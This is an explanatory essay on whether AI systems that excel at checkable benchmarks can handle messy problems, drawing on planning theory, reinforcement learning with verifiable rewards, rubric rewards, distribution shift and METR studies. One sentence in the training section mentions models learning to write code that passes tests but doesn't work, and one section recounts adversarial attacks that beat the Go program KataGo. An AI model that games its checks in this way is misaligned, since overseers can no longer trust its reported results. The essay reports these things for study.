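# Can AI systems that do well on clear-cut questions handle messy problems involving politics, emotion and bias?

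## What makes a problem clear-cut or messy

A language model is an AI system that learns from large amounts of text to produce text, and its developers often train it further to reason and use tools. ChatGPT and Claude are the most familiar examples. A language model works as an agent when it takes a series of actions with tools, such as searching files or sending messages. A decision-support system only gives a person a score, warning or recommendation, and the person makes the decision. Hospitals and welfare offices used such systems long before any of them included language models.

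Researchers mostly compare AI systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The rule is easiest to write for a clear-cut problem, which states the goal, supplies the needed facts and has an answer that someone can check. Much of the work of doctors, judges, managers and councillors involves messy problems, in which the goal, the facts, the causes or the standard of success are unclear, changing or disputed. A system that excels at clear-cut problems could be of little help with messy ones, or its skill could carry over almost entirely.

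By late 2026, AI systems were scoring close to the maximum on some of the hardest clear-cut tests. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set of 43 problems in FrontierMath Tier 4, a research-level mathematics test from the institute Epoch AI, which then declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). The best score at the launch in July 2025, on the original 50 problems, was about 5%. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of abstract puzzles that require working out a new rule from a few examples. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes it as a measure of "passive fluid intelligence", in contrast to the interactive ARC-AGI-3, on which Astra scored 62.7% in September under ARC Prize's standard set-up. The order of the leading models also depends on who evaluates them. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon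 to lead the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent scorecard, with 65 points, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. On Arena, where people vote on answers without knowing which model wrote them, Carbon came first in the last full week of November and Fable 5.2 came eighth. *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), which the Chinese technology site IT之家 published with the Arena ranking, adds that these votes reflect users' preferences and do not measure absolute ability.

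A checkable score can miss most of what matters in an answer. In *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models*, Zhou and Shbita (2026) tested a dummy "model" on IFEval, a benchmark of formatting instructions. The dummy ignored every instruction and printed the same letters each time. It scored 17.55, against 19.72 for GPT-2, an early language model, because the automatic checks measured features such as length and letter frequency and never content. GPT-2 was a weak model, so the result is weak evidence about scores near 100. Zhou and Shbita also note that most benchmarks assume tasks with one correct answer or a narrow range of them.

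### Two papers from 1973

The distinction is much older than language models. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, asked in 1973 whether "ill structured" problems lay beyond the reach of computer programs. (Walter Reitman had earlier called them "ill defined", the term that Zhou and Shbita still use.) Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, started from the opposite case. A problem is well structured, he wrote, to the extent that it has some or all of these features:

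1. There is a definite test for any proposed solution, and a machine can apply it.
2. The solver can represent the starting point, the goal and every state in between.
3. The solver can represent the moves from one state to another, including moves it might consider and then find illegal.
4. The solver can represent anything it may learn about the problem along the way.
5. Where the problem involves acting on the world, the solver's picture of what each action does is completely accurate.
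6. All of this takes only a practicable amount of computation and search.

Designing a house meets almost none of the criteria for a well-structured problem. The architect starts with no test for a good house, the possible materials range from wood to ice, and drawings don't predict everything the finished building will do. Frank Lloyd Wright's roofs, for example, often leaked. In Simon's account, architects still manage to design houses by breaking the job into pieces. A piece such as the heating system soon becomes well structured, with a target temperature, a coldest expected day and a known rate of heat loss. He said the same of chess, where choosing a single move is a fairly well-structured problem, but playing a whole game means redefining the problem after each of the opponent's replies.

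From this Simon concluded that there is no real boundary between the two types and that AI would need no new kind of mechanism to handle ill-structured problems. The programs of his day lacked a very large memory that could supply relevant knowledge at the right moment. Language models now have something like it. Reed (2016) reviewed four decades of later research in *The Structure of Ill-Structured (and Well-Structured) Problems Revisited* and agreed with Simon that the same principles apply to all problems, but added that they apply differently as problems become less structured.

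Two Berkeley professors of design and planning reached nearly the opposite conclusion in the same year. In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, Rittel and Webber (1973) described solving an equation, analyzing a chemical compound and forcing checkmate in five moves as "tame" problems. They called almost every public policy question, such as where to put a freeway or how to adjust a tax rate, "wicked", meaning tricky or malignant rather than ill-intentioned. They listed ten properties of wicked problems, including that they have no definitive statement, that their solutions are good or bad rather than true or false, and that every attempt to solve them has effects nobody can undo.

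The papers agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Simon said, with what he admitted was slight exaggeration, that there are no well structured problems, only ill structured ones that someone has formalized. For Rittel and Webber, formalizing the problem is the wicked part, and somebody has already made the important decisions by the time an optimization method can start. Simon argued, however, that if all the difficulty lay in the setup, only the first in a series of similar tasks would be difficult.

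That reply works for chess positions, but it works less well if Rittel and Webber are right that each wicked problem is "essentially unique", because San Francisco's answers about its subway may then mislead a city whose people commute differently. In both of Simon's long examples, somebody had the authority to say what counted as good. The architect has a client, and a Board approved the battleship's design after officials settled their conflicts at a round table. With a freeway, many parties have an equal claim to judge the plan, and none has the authority to settle the question. Simon's argument may well hold for vague goals and scattered knowledge, but it barely addresses disagreement about values.

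### When experience teaches the wrong lesson

Neither paper says much about how a problem-solver becomes good at its work in the first place. The psychologist Robin Hogarth took up that question. In a "kind" learning environment, Hogarth (2002), in *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition?*, wrote, people get accurate and timely feedback. In a "wicked" one the feedback is missing or misleading, and people can grow confident in judgements that are quite wrong. (The word is the same as Rittel and Webber's, but here it describes the conditions of learning and not the problem itself.)

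The standard illustration comes from the medical writer Lewis Thomas. A New York physician in the early twentieth century was famous for spotting typhoid fever before anyone else could. He felt patients' tongues and predicted who would develop the disease. His predictions always came true because his hands carried it from one patient to the next, and each success strengthened his faith in the method.

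*The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) develops this idea by comparing the setting in which someone learns with the setting in which that person applies the lesson. If the two match, apart from random error, the environment is kind. If they differ systematically, it is wicked. For example, a manager who hires by test score never sees how the rejected candidates would have performed. The people she hires may get excellent mentors, which makes the test look better than it is. The local university may then lower its admission standards, changing the pool of applicants without her knowledge. When this last kind of mismatch affects an AI system, engineers call it distribution shift. Random noise can make prediction very hard even in a kind environment. A larger sample helps with noise, but more data filtered in the same way repeats the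 same mistake.

### Five sources of mess

Between them, these writers describe five things that can make a problem messy. These often occur together, but they have different remedies, so it helps to distinguish them.

An unclear goal can make a problem messy. Rittel and Webber use poverty as their example. If poverty means low income, the cause might be the economy or workers' lack of skills, and the lack of skills might in turn come from problems in the schools. Each way of stating the problem implies a remedy, so nobody can fix the goal first and look for solutions afterwards. There is also no point at which the work is finished, so planners stop when they run out of time, money or patience.

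Facts may also be missing, or be spread among people who have not yet spoken to each other. About fourteen departments contributed to the final arrangements for Simon's battleship, and the overlaps between their requirements generally became clear only when the drawings were nearly complete.

Interacting causes are a third source of messiness, since a change in one place has effects elsewhere. In Rittel and Webber's example, an office that computerizes its paperwork may save money but become harder to reorganize, because the new system reinforces the old structure.

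Late or noisy feedback also makes a problem messy. The effects of an experimental curriculum last into pupils' adult lives, and a city cannot build a freeway just to see how it works. By the time the results are in, other things that affect them have changed too. Even prompt results can mislead, as the typhoid physician shows.

The last source of messiness is disputed values, where people want opposite things even though each is sure what they want. This is easy to confuse with an unclear goal, where one person is unsure what she wants and more thought or information may help her. Better search tools will help a great deal with scattered facts but very little with disputed values.

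### One question from a hospital and one from a council

An examiner might ask medical students which drug treats a particular infection. The laboratory has identified the bacterium and tested it against four antibiotics, the patient is allergic to one of them, and the examiner has an answer key. None of the five sources of messiness is present. The same question is a little messier at the bedside. The laboratory result may be a day or two away, and the patient may not remember which drug once gave her a rash. If she improves, the drug may have cured her, or she may have recovered without it.

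A council considering whether to close a care home might want to save money, protect residents from an unsafe building, or improve care across the district, and it may not have decided which.

| Source of mess | Infection, in an examination | Infection, at the bedside | Care home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear goal | No | No: cure the patient safely | Yes: savings, safety or better care |
| Missing or scattered facts | No | Yes: test results, past allergies | Yes: families, staff, inspectors and accountants each know a part |
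| Interacting causes | No | Some: other illnesses and medicines | Yes: rumours of closure make staff leave, which makes the home less safe |
| Late or noisy feedback | No | Some: many patients recover anyway | Yes: nobody sees what would have happened had it stayed open |
| Disputed values | No | Few: strong antibiotics now against resistance later | Yes: residents, relatives, staff and taxpayers |

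Parts of the care-home question are still clear-cut, such as how much the repairs would cost, how many beds are free within ten miles, and how much notice the law requires. A language model may answer all of these well, as Simon's account of the architect suggests, but the councillors would still have to decide what to do.

### Where politics, emotion and bias come in

Politics most obviously makes problems messy through disputed values, but it also shapes what people accept as fact. Rittel and Webber imagine a city that blames street crime on a shortage of police and hires more officers. Arrests and offences both rise. Supporters can say that crime would have risen even more without the policy, or that it is too early to tell, and no experiment will settle the matter. People pick the explanation that suits their intentions, and the analyst's "world view" has the most influence on which explanation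 prevails. In the care-home case, one councillor will blame the home's deficit on bad management and another on years of low funding, and each diagnosis leads to a different remedy.

Hogarth describes emotion as typically an automatic response to a particular stimulus. He cites an experiment by Seymour Epstein and colleagues about two women who each reach the airport half an hour late. One learns that her flight left on time, and the other that hers was delayed and has only just gone. People say that the second woman would be more annoyed, but also that a rational person would see no difference, since both have missed the flight. An adviser who gave only the rational answer would be right about the flight but wouldn't help the woman who was upset. Emotion is therefore part of a messy problem in two ways. It influences the judgement of the people deciding, and the distress or relief of the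 people affected is part of the outcome. For example, moving a ninety-year-old resident out of her home can harm her in ways that don't appear in a budget.

"Bias" has three meanings that the research often runs together.

A reasoning error is a systematic departure from what the evidence supports. Hogarth and colleagues give the example of survivorship bias. Fund companies drop their worst funds, so investors who look only at the surviving funds overestimate past returns. Unequal treatment of groups means that a person or system treats people worse because of their group, or makes more mistakes about one group than about another. Political slant is a consistent lean towards one side of a disputed question, in what someone asserts, what they leave out or which terms they use.

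All three could appear in one report to the council. Its writer might judge the home by a single terrible inspection and forget ten good ones. The consultation might run only online and so miss residents with dementia. The text might call the closure a "modernization" throughout, or a "cut". Some of these faults are easier to measure than others. A reasoning error can usually be checked against a right answer. Measuring unequal treatment requires first choosing a definition of equality, and Rittel and Webber held that no objective definition exists. Slant is even harder to measure, because people on each side will disagree about where the neutral midpoint is.

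### What it would mean to handle a messy problem

Without an answer sheet, researchers mostly judge an AI system's work by one of four standards. Each standard needs a human baseline, a measure of how well people do on the same task under comparable conditions.

Agreement with experts is the easiest standard to measure. If a system agrees with a specialist in 75% of cases, it is about as good as this standard can show when two specialists agree with each other 76% of the time, but poor when they agree 95% of the time. Experts can also share an error. For example, a panel that admired the typhoid physician would have marked down anyone who doubted him.

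Better outcomes, such as more patients recovering or fewer former residents ending up in hospital, are closer to what people care about. But raw outcomes mostly reflect how hard the cases were, so they need to be compared with how similar cases would have turned out if people had decided them in the usual way, with the time and information they usually have. Almost any system would look bad compared with an ideal decision-maker and too good compared with no decision at all.

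Calibrated uncertainty means that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. This matters most where feedback is slow, since a council has to act on the forecast long before it learns the result. Calibration is not enough, however, because if 30 in every 100 residents fall ill after a move, a forecaster who gives every resident a 30% chance is perfectly calibrated but has not helped the council decide whom to protect. Human forecasts on the same cases give some idea of how much anyone could have known.

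Rittel and Webber argue that experts have no special right to say which solution is good. If they are right, acceptance by the people affected is the hardest standard to avoid, but it is also the easiest to misread. Residents may resent a closure whoever recommends it, so their anger at an AI system's advice means little until someone compares it with their anger at the same advice from a council officer. Approval needs the same comparison, because a system that flatters people may win more of it than an honest official would.

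## Why skill on checkable tasks might or might not carry over

Much of the recent progress of language models in mathematics and programming comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check scores the model's answers, for example by comparing them with known ones. This training uses only clear-cut problems, so its value for messy ones depends on how far the skill carries over.

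### Training with an answer key

The training runs in a loop:

1. The model receives a problem and writes several answers to it, say sixteen. Its choice of words is partly random, so the answers differ.
2. A checker scores each answer, usually 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. An algorithm adjusts the model so that answers scoring above the group's average become more likely and those scoring below it become less likely.
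4. The loop starts again with new problems.

If four of the sixteen answers are right, the expected reward on that problem (the average score over many attempts) is about 0.25. The adjustment favours whatever the four right answers did differently, and after enough rounds the model may solve the problem most of the time. If all sixteen get the same score, the model learns nothing from that problem, because training relies on differences between the scores.

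*Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) defines the reward as 1 when the final answer in a response matches the reference answer, and 0 otherwise. Developers train the model to get the highest average reward across all the problems. They often subtract a penalty when the model drifts too far from its earlier behaviour.

Without a checker, training has no reward r to raise. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the areas where checkers exist: mathematics, computer code, formal logic, factual questions with an answer in a database, and games with a winner. Even in these areas, a model can learn to exploit a weak checker, for instance by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't work.

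Building a good checker takes effort even for office software. *UI-Mate* (2026), which describes training agents to operate computer programs, requires every task to have a starting state, a finished state, and a piece of code that scores the first 0 and the second 1. The developers then test and repair that code separately, because it could score both states correctly and still misjudge what the instructions asked for. Nobody could write such code for the council's decision about its care home, because the councillors would first have to agree on the finished state and then wait years to find out whether they had reached it.

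### Using a rubric instead

An older method replaces the checker with a reward model, a second model that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and scores new ones. This works for almost any question, but reward models also learn irrelevant preferences, such as for long answers or a particular format, as Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Rubrics as Rewards*.

Gunjal and colleagues tried a method between the two. A rubric is a list of criteria by which a grader marks open-ended work. For each of about 20,000 medical questions, a language model read a reference answer and wrote 7 to 20 criteria, labelling each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. A smaller model then went through the usual training loop, with sixteen answers to each question, and a third model graded them. In one version the grader ticks off the criteria separately and the reward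 is the weighted share that the answer meets:

r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Each c is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. Each w is the criterion's weight, which is 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.9 for criteria about avoiding a pitfall, 0.7 for important ones and 0.3 for optional ones.

Suppose the rubric for treating an infection has one criterion of each kind. The answer should name an effective drug (essential), avoid false reassurance (pitfall), ask about allergies (important) and say how long the treatment lasts (optional). An answer that does everything except ask about allergies gets a fairly high score, 2.2 out of 2.9 or 0.76, even though it could harm an allergic patient.

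The version that did best overall gave the grader the whole rubric and asked for a single mark out of ten. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with physician-written criteria, models trained this way scored up to 31% higher in relative terms than models trained on marks given without a rubric. A smaller comparison suggests that expert knowledge accounts for part of the gain. Models trained with rubrics based on reference answers scored 35.9%, compared with 32.0% for rubrics written without reference answers and 23.9% for no rubric.

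GPT-4o mini graded both the training answers and the final HealthBench answers, so some of the improvement may come from learning to write answers that this grader scores highly. This is a less likely explanation for the gain of up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test with fixed answers.

Developers can also mix the methods. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes work in which combining checkers for closed problems with rubrics for open ones worked better than using either alone. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) turns open-ended tasks into multiple-choice questions that a checker can score, though somebody still has to judge beforehand which option is better.

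Rubrics work best when experts broadly agree on what a good answer contains but it can be written in many ways. Anyone writing a rubric for the care-home report would have to decide how much money saved would outweigh a resident's distress, and the councillors disagree about that. Rittel and Webber's complaint about formalizing public problems applies here too, because whoever sets the rubric's weights makes the important decision before training begins.

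### What happens outside the training subject

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether training on mathematics improves other skills, using more than 20 publicly available models tuned for reasoning. Most of the models that did well in mathematics failed to carry the gains over to other areas, and the kind of training predicted which ones succeeded.

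To isolate that factor, Huan and colleagues trained two copies of one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same mathematics problems. They trained one copy with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, and the other to imitate worked solutions from a stronger model. The table gives percentage scores.

| Test | Before training | Reinforcement learning | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 60.4 | 87.8 | 85.0 |
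| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| IFEval (formatting instructions) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
| HaluEval (recognizing false statements) | 35.7 | 40.7 | 2.3 |

The two copies are nearly equal in mathematics, but imitation badly damaged some of the model's other abilities. Huan and colleagues found that imitation also changed the model's internal workings and word choice much more than reinforcement learning did. Reinforcement learning mostly shifted logical words such as "but" and "so", which fits the idea that the model was learning to reason rather than memorize a subject. But every test in the table has an answer key, so the experiment shows transfer only from one clear-cut problem to another.

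Yin and colleagues trained copies of a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on either mathematics problems or ordinary chat requests, and scored the answers with either a checker or a reward model. They then measured open-ended quality with AlpacaEval, in which a judge model compares two answers to the same request. The untrained model won 4.3% of these comparisons. Training on mathematics with a checker raised that to 29.9%, and training on chat requests with a reward model raised it to 61.2%.

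Training on mathematics therefore improved chat performance considerably, but far less than training on chat directly. A similar model trained on 46 times as many checkable problems, from many subjects, did no better, reaching only 30.3%. Training on chat carried over to mathematics almost completely. The chat-trained copy scored 79.2% on MATH500 without ever seeing an answer key, compared with 79.8% for the copy trained on mathematics.

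A second judge model gave lower scores (8.9% and 21.9%) but the same order. Both judges are language models, though, and the reward model was trained on much the same kind of preferences as the test measures. Writing an answer that a judge prefers is also very different from settling a dispute. Yin and colleagues tested only single replies from small models with extended reasoning switched off, while the leading developers combine several kinds of training in far larger models. Their results are better evidence of what a checker leaves out than of the limits of a finished product.

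### When the mix of cases changes, or the right answer does

How well a skill carries over also depends on the cases a system meets in use. Let x stand for what the system can see about a case and y for the right answer. P(x) is how often each kind of case comes up. P(y|x) is how likely each answer is to be right, given what the system can see. Multiplied together, they give the probability of meeting a particular case with a particular answer:

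P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y|x)

Distribution shift means that this probability is different in use from what it was in training or testing, and either factor can be responsible.

Suppose a diagnostic system is right in 95% of common cases and 60% of rare ones. If nine patients in ten are common cases, its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60% = 91.5%. At a specialist clinic where half the patients are rare cases, its accuracy falls to 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 60% = 77.5%. The system is as good as before at each kind of case, and only the mix of cases, P(x), has changed. A clinic that knows both rates can work out the new total in advance, and training on more rare cases may raise it. Developers who tested the system on the original mix had little reason to do that training, because even perfect performance on rare cases would have added only four percentage points.

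P(y|x) changes when the correct answer for the same evidence changes. Suppose resistance spreads among bacteria, and the usual drug stops working in a fifth of the common cases that the system used to get right. The system's accuracy on common cases drops from 95% to 76%, and its overall accuracy at the original clinic drops from 91.5% to 74.4%. The clinic couldn't have predicted this from the old test data, and the patients look just as they did before, so it needs results from new patients to detect the drop.

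Supplying a missing fact can turn a case where the system would fail unpredictably into an ordinary question. For example, once the laboratory reports that the bacterium is resistant, the case is a new input with a known answer, and a well-trained system may handle it easily.

Some shifts come from the way people collected the data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a program for diagnosing skin cancer that relied heavily on ink marks around lesions. Doctors had drawn the marks around lesions they thought were cancerous before anyone took the photographs. An unmarked lesion in those photographs was therefore probably harmless, but a missing mark tells you nothing in a clinic where no doctor has looked yet. The same danger is a good reason to retest a hospital's sepsis warning score in each new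 place that uses it.

### Equal scores can hide different systems

D'Amour and colleagues showed that systems with the same test score often fail in different ways, which makes it harder to plan for distribution shift. They trained the same kind of model repeatedly on the same data, changing only arbitrary details such as the random numbers that set its starting point. The resulting models did equally well on ordinary tests but differed on "stress tests", which measured performance on particular groups of patients, used altered images, or changed one detail of an example to see whether the answer changed too.

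The cause is underspecification, which means that many different solutions would do about equally well on held-out data from the same source, so nothing in the training procedure selects the one its developers want. For example, if the only check is that two numbers add up to 10, then 5 and 5 pass, and so do 9 and 1. The difference matters only when a later task depends on the first number alone.

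D'Amour and colleagues found underspecification in every application they studied, including medical imaging, language and predictions from health records. Their models date from 2020 and learned from much narrower data than today's language models. More varied training should rule out many of the bad solutions, but the underlying problem remains. Two of Yin and colleagues' models differed by less than a point on MATH500 and by 31 points on AlpacaEval. The researchers had deliberately trained them differently, but a buyer who saw only the mathematics scores could not have told them apart.

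### How a champion Go program lost

KataGo plays Go, a board game with fixed rules and a clear winner, far better than any human. It learned mainly by playing against itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), researchers trained an opponent solely to find KataGo's weaknesses. The opponent learned to lure KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the ring, a danger an amateur would spot. One of the researchers learned the trick and beat several top programs without a computer's help.

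The opponent won 97% of its games when KataGo considered 4,096 possible continuations, or "visits", for each move, although about 64 visits are enough for superhuman play. The rules had not changed, so the best move in any position, and therefore P(y|x) in the earlier formula, stayed the same. The opponent had only steered the game towards positions, or values of x, that were rare in KataGo's training.

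KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its practice games from positions of this kind. After a few months, the new version beat the original attacker in 94.1% of games even without looking ahead, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. But Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, kept training new attackers and kept winning:

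- Against the version from December 2023, a modified ring attack won 65% of games at 4,096 visits. Another attack, which tricked KataGo into giving away two stones for nothing, won 91% at 512 visits.
- Against the version from May 2024, which had practised against both of those attacks, a larger ring won 56% of games at 65,536 visits.
- Tseng and colleagues then ran nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns to improve. A fresh attacker still beat the final defender in 81% of games at 512 visits, after less than 5% of the computation that had gone into the defender.
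- A Go program with a completely different type of neural network was also vulnerable.

The defences stopped the attacks they had been trained on, and *Beyond the Board*, a summary from the research group FAR.AI, puts the success rate of the December 2023 ring attack at only 27% when KataGo used 65,536 visits. New attacks also took more computation to find. But the defenders seemed to learn particular shapes of ring rather than the general idea, which people pick up quickly. The type of network has been ruled out as the cause, so Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because an opponent identical to oneself rarely tries anything strange.

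KataGo still beats people who play normally, so its defeats are most relevant to messy problems where somebody is looking for weaknesses, as opposing lawyers and lobbyists do. They are less relevant to problems without an opponent, such as diagnosing an unusual rash. KataGo's training was also extremely narrow, so its defeats are a poor guide to how often language models fail. They do show that superhuman average performance doesn't guarantee sound judgement in unfamiliar positions, even in a clear-cut game like Go.

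### Reasons to expect transfer

A language model's training data is far more varied than KataGo's. It is likely to include medical case reports, court judgments, council minutes and letters of complaint. A case is out of distribution when it is unlike those in the training data, so broader data leaves fewer such cases. A council that has never closed a care home may be facing a situation that dozens of other councils have written about.

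General reasoning may also help, because working out consequences, noticing contradictions and checking assumptions are useful in almost any problem. This fits Simon's view that ill-structured problems need no new kind of mechanism. Yin and colleagues' model improved from 58.5% to 82.9% on HumanEval, a programming test, after training on mathematics that included almost no programming. Its improvement on the mathematics test came from better reasoning and hardly at all from tidier answers.

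A sceptic might reply that the models are just recognizing patterns from similar problems. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues, 2026) tested that idea with invented languages. The models received each language's rules in plain English, with no examples, and the rules conflicted with common patterns in ordinary text. Each rule was clearly followed by at least one model, and some models got difficult translations exactly right. Results varied a lot between models, which included GPT-4o and others well behind the current leaders. The paper claims only that this kind of abstraction exists, not that it is reliable or like human understanding.

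Wide reading also has limits. It doesn't include what a resident's daughter has told nobody, and it can be out of date about a place where P(y|x), the probability of an outcome given the circumstances, has changed. Published accounts may also favour closures that went well, a selection effect like the one in Hogarth and colleagues' hiring example.

### Reasons to doubt it

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that benchmarks measure progress in methods well but progress in applications badly. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of bar exam takers, but they argue that this "tells us remarkably little about AI's ability to practice law" because the exam gives too much weight to subject knowledge, a strength of language models, and too little to practical skills that are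 hard to test on a computer.

Another part of their case is that equally accurate systems can differ in reliability. For example, two systems might each answer 90% of questions correctly. If one always fails on the same recognizable 10%, its users learn when to ask somebody else. If the other may get any question wrong one time in ten, its users have to check everything. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) reports that Narayanan, Kapoor and several co-authors have since proposed measuring reliability separately from accuracy.

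Narayanan and Kapoor also make a broader argument that allows for capable AI systems. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* describes a long series of steps between a new capability and its effects on society. Companies have to build products, people have to learn to use them, and institutions have to change their rules and habits. Narayanan and Kapoor expect each step to take time even if the technology improves quickly, and a more capable model cannot remove most of the obstacles, such as a hospital's rules about who may change a prescription.

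Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI systems will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams of them, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think skilled forecasters are already close to the limit of what anyone can know in advance. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, objects that evolution never selected people for forecasting, so there is no reason to think they are near the best possible score. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that human ability comes from tools and training as well as biology, and that better tools will help human forecasters too. They and Alexander disagree about how much room for improvement is left, and forecasts with known outcomes can help settle that.

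By May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged growing evidence that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods without getting stuck. In their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) and three colleagues examined Google's claim that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. The prompt was many thousands of lines long, and Google published neither the prompt nor the code. If the agents did what Google claims, the result is impressive, but people had probably already done the messy part by turning a vague goal into a detailed specification.

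### Predictions that later evidence can test

The two positions lead to different expectations about the evidence in the sections that follow.

| Evidence | If skill mostly carries over | If it mostly does not |
|---|---|---|
| Clean tasks with one added difficulty | Small losses, which shrink as models improve | Large losses, even among models with near-perfect scores on the clean version |
| Long projects | Success with vague instructions as well as detailed ones | Success mainly where somebody has specified the task closely |
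| Emotion, bias and politics | Better reasoning brings better judgement and fairer treatment | Little connection between reasoning scores and behaviour |
| Forecasts | AI systems clearly overtake the best human teams | Accuracy levels off near that of the best teams |
| Trials and systems in use | Benefits to patients and clients grow along with test scores | Test scores rise much faster than benefits |

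If a trial finds that doctors with an AI system do no better than doctors without one, the system may have given poor advice, or the doctors may have ignored good advice. If Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about institutions is right, we should expect doctors to ignore good advice even from an excellent system. Researchers can tell which happened if they also record how well the system does alone on the same patients.

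Skill may also carry over better for some of the five sources of mess than for others. Wide reading and good reasoning may partly make up for scattered facts, but late or misleading feedback is harder to overcome because it also spoils the training data.

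## Tests that add one difficulty to a clean task

Messy problems usually combine several difficulties, so when an AI system handles one badly, it is hard to tell which difficulty caused the failure. Researchers can separate them by changing one feature of a task, keeping the rest of the task and the model the same, and measuring how far the score falls. A model that solves 90% of the clean problems and 60% of the changed ones has lost 30 percentage points, or a third of its original score. Papers use both measures, and the second makes the loss look larger.

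It is hard to add one difficulty to a task without changing anything else. Splitting a question into pieces, for example, also changes its wording, so a good experiment includes a version that has the new wording but keeps the question whole.

### The same code with a different marker

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark, consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. An AI agent writes code for each problem, and an automatic grader runs tests on it. In March 2026, METR, a non-profit institute that measures what AI systems can do, had such code reviewed by project maintainers, the people who decide which changes to accept. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes, covering 95 of the problems, and decided whether they would accept each one. They didn't know whether a person or an AI system had written it. The code came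 from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted in the past. They accepted only 68% of these. METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%. The maintainers' scores were on average 24.2 percentage points lower than the automatic ones after this adjustment, and 34.9 points lower without it. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

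The tests had missed that some of the rejected changes didn't fix the problem or broke other code. Other rejected changes worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Claude 4 Opus got barely more changes accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but far more of its rejected changes failed only on style. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mostly on style, where GPT-5 was much weaker than the Claude models.

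METR does not conclude that agents cannot write acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human developer usually gets comments and revises, and METR expects that better instructions would fix many of the faults. The maintainers also worked without their usual automatic checks. It is unclear whether the gap is growing. Acceptance rose more slowly than test scores across all five models, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when METR counted only models that were the best available at their release.

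METR's *Research Update*, an earlier and smaller study from August 2025, estimated how much work such faults leave for other people. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects and passed the tests 38% of the time. METR's researchers then read 15 of its submissions and found none that was ready to use. Only four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. METR estimated, very roughly, that repairing a submission that had passed would take 26 minutes, about a third of the 1.3 hours that the original maintainers had spent on each task on average.

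In both studies, the task left a standard unstated. Maintainers know what good code looks like in their project and mostly agree on it, so the goal is only mildly unclear. An agent could learn much of this standard from the existing code or a reviewer's comments. The care home problem is much harder, because a second draft won't help if the councillors want different things.

### Counting what makes a task messy

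*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. The paper also includes one of the few attempts to measure how messy tasks are. METR's raters checked software and research tasks for 16 features, such as whether mistakes were irreversible, whether the situation changed while the agent was working, and whether the instructions left out part of how the work would be scored. Each feature present added one point to the task's messiness score.

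The average task scored 3.2 out of 16 for messiness, and none scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. For each extra point, agents' success rates were about 8 percentage points lower than task length would predict. But this compares different tasks, so something else about the messier ones may have made them hard. The raters' list also leaned towards features that already seemed to trouble AI systems.

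In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin points out that no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. He argues that this should have been the main result because those tasks are closer to real work. Kwa and colleagues emphasize instead that, on tasks that take people less than an hour, success rates had risen by about 40 percentage points since January 2023 in both the messier and tidier halves.

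Both findings are true of the same data. Witkin's figure shows what an employer could have trusted those models to do. It is low partly because the messier tasks also tend to be longer. The trend is more useful for predicting what comes next, and it is evidence against the idea that this kind of mess stops progress. The newest model in the paper is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, so 30% is a poor guide to the current leaders. Nine months later, one of the paper's main authors wrote, in a list of the paper's limits for METR, that time horizons had grown about sixfold.

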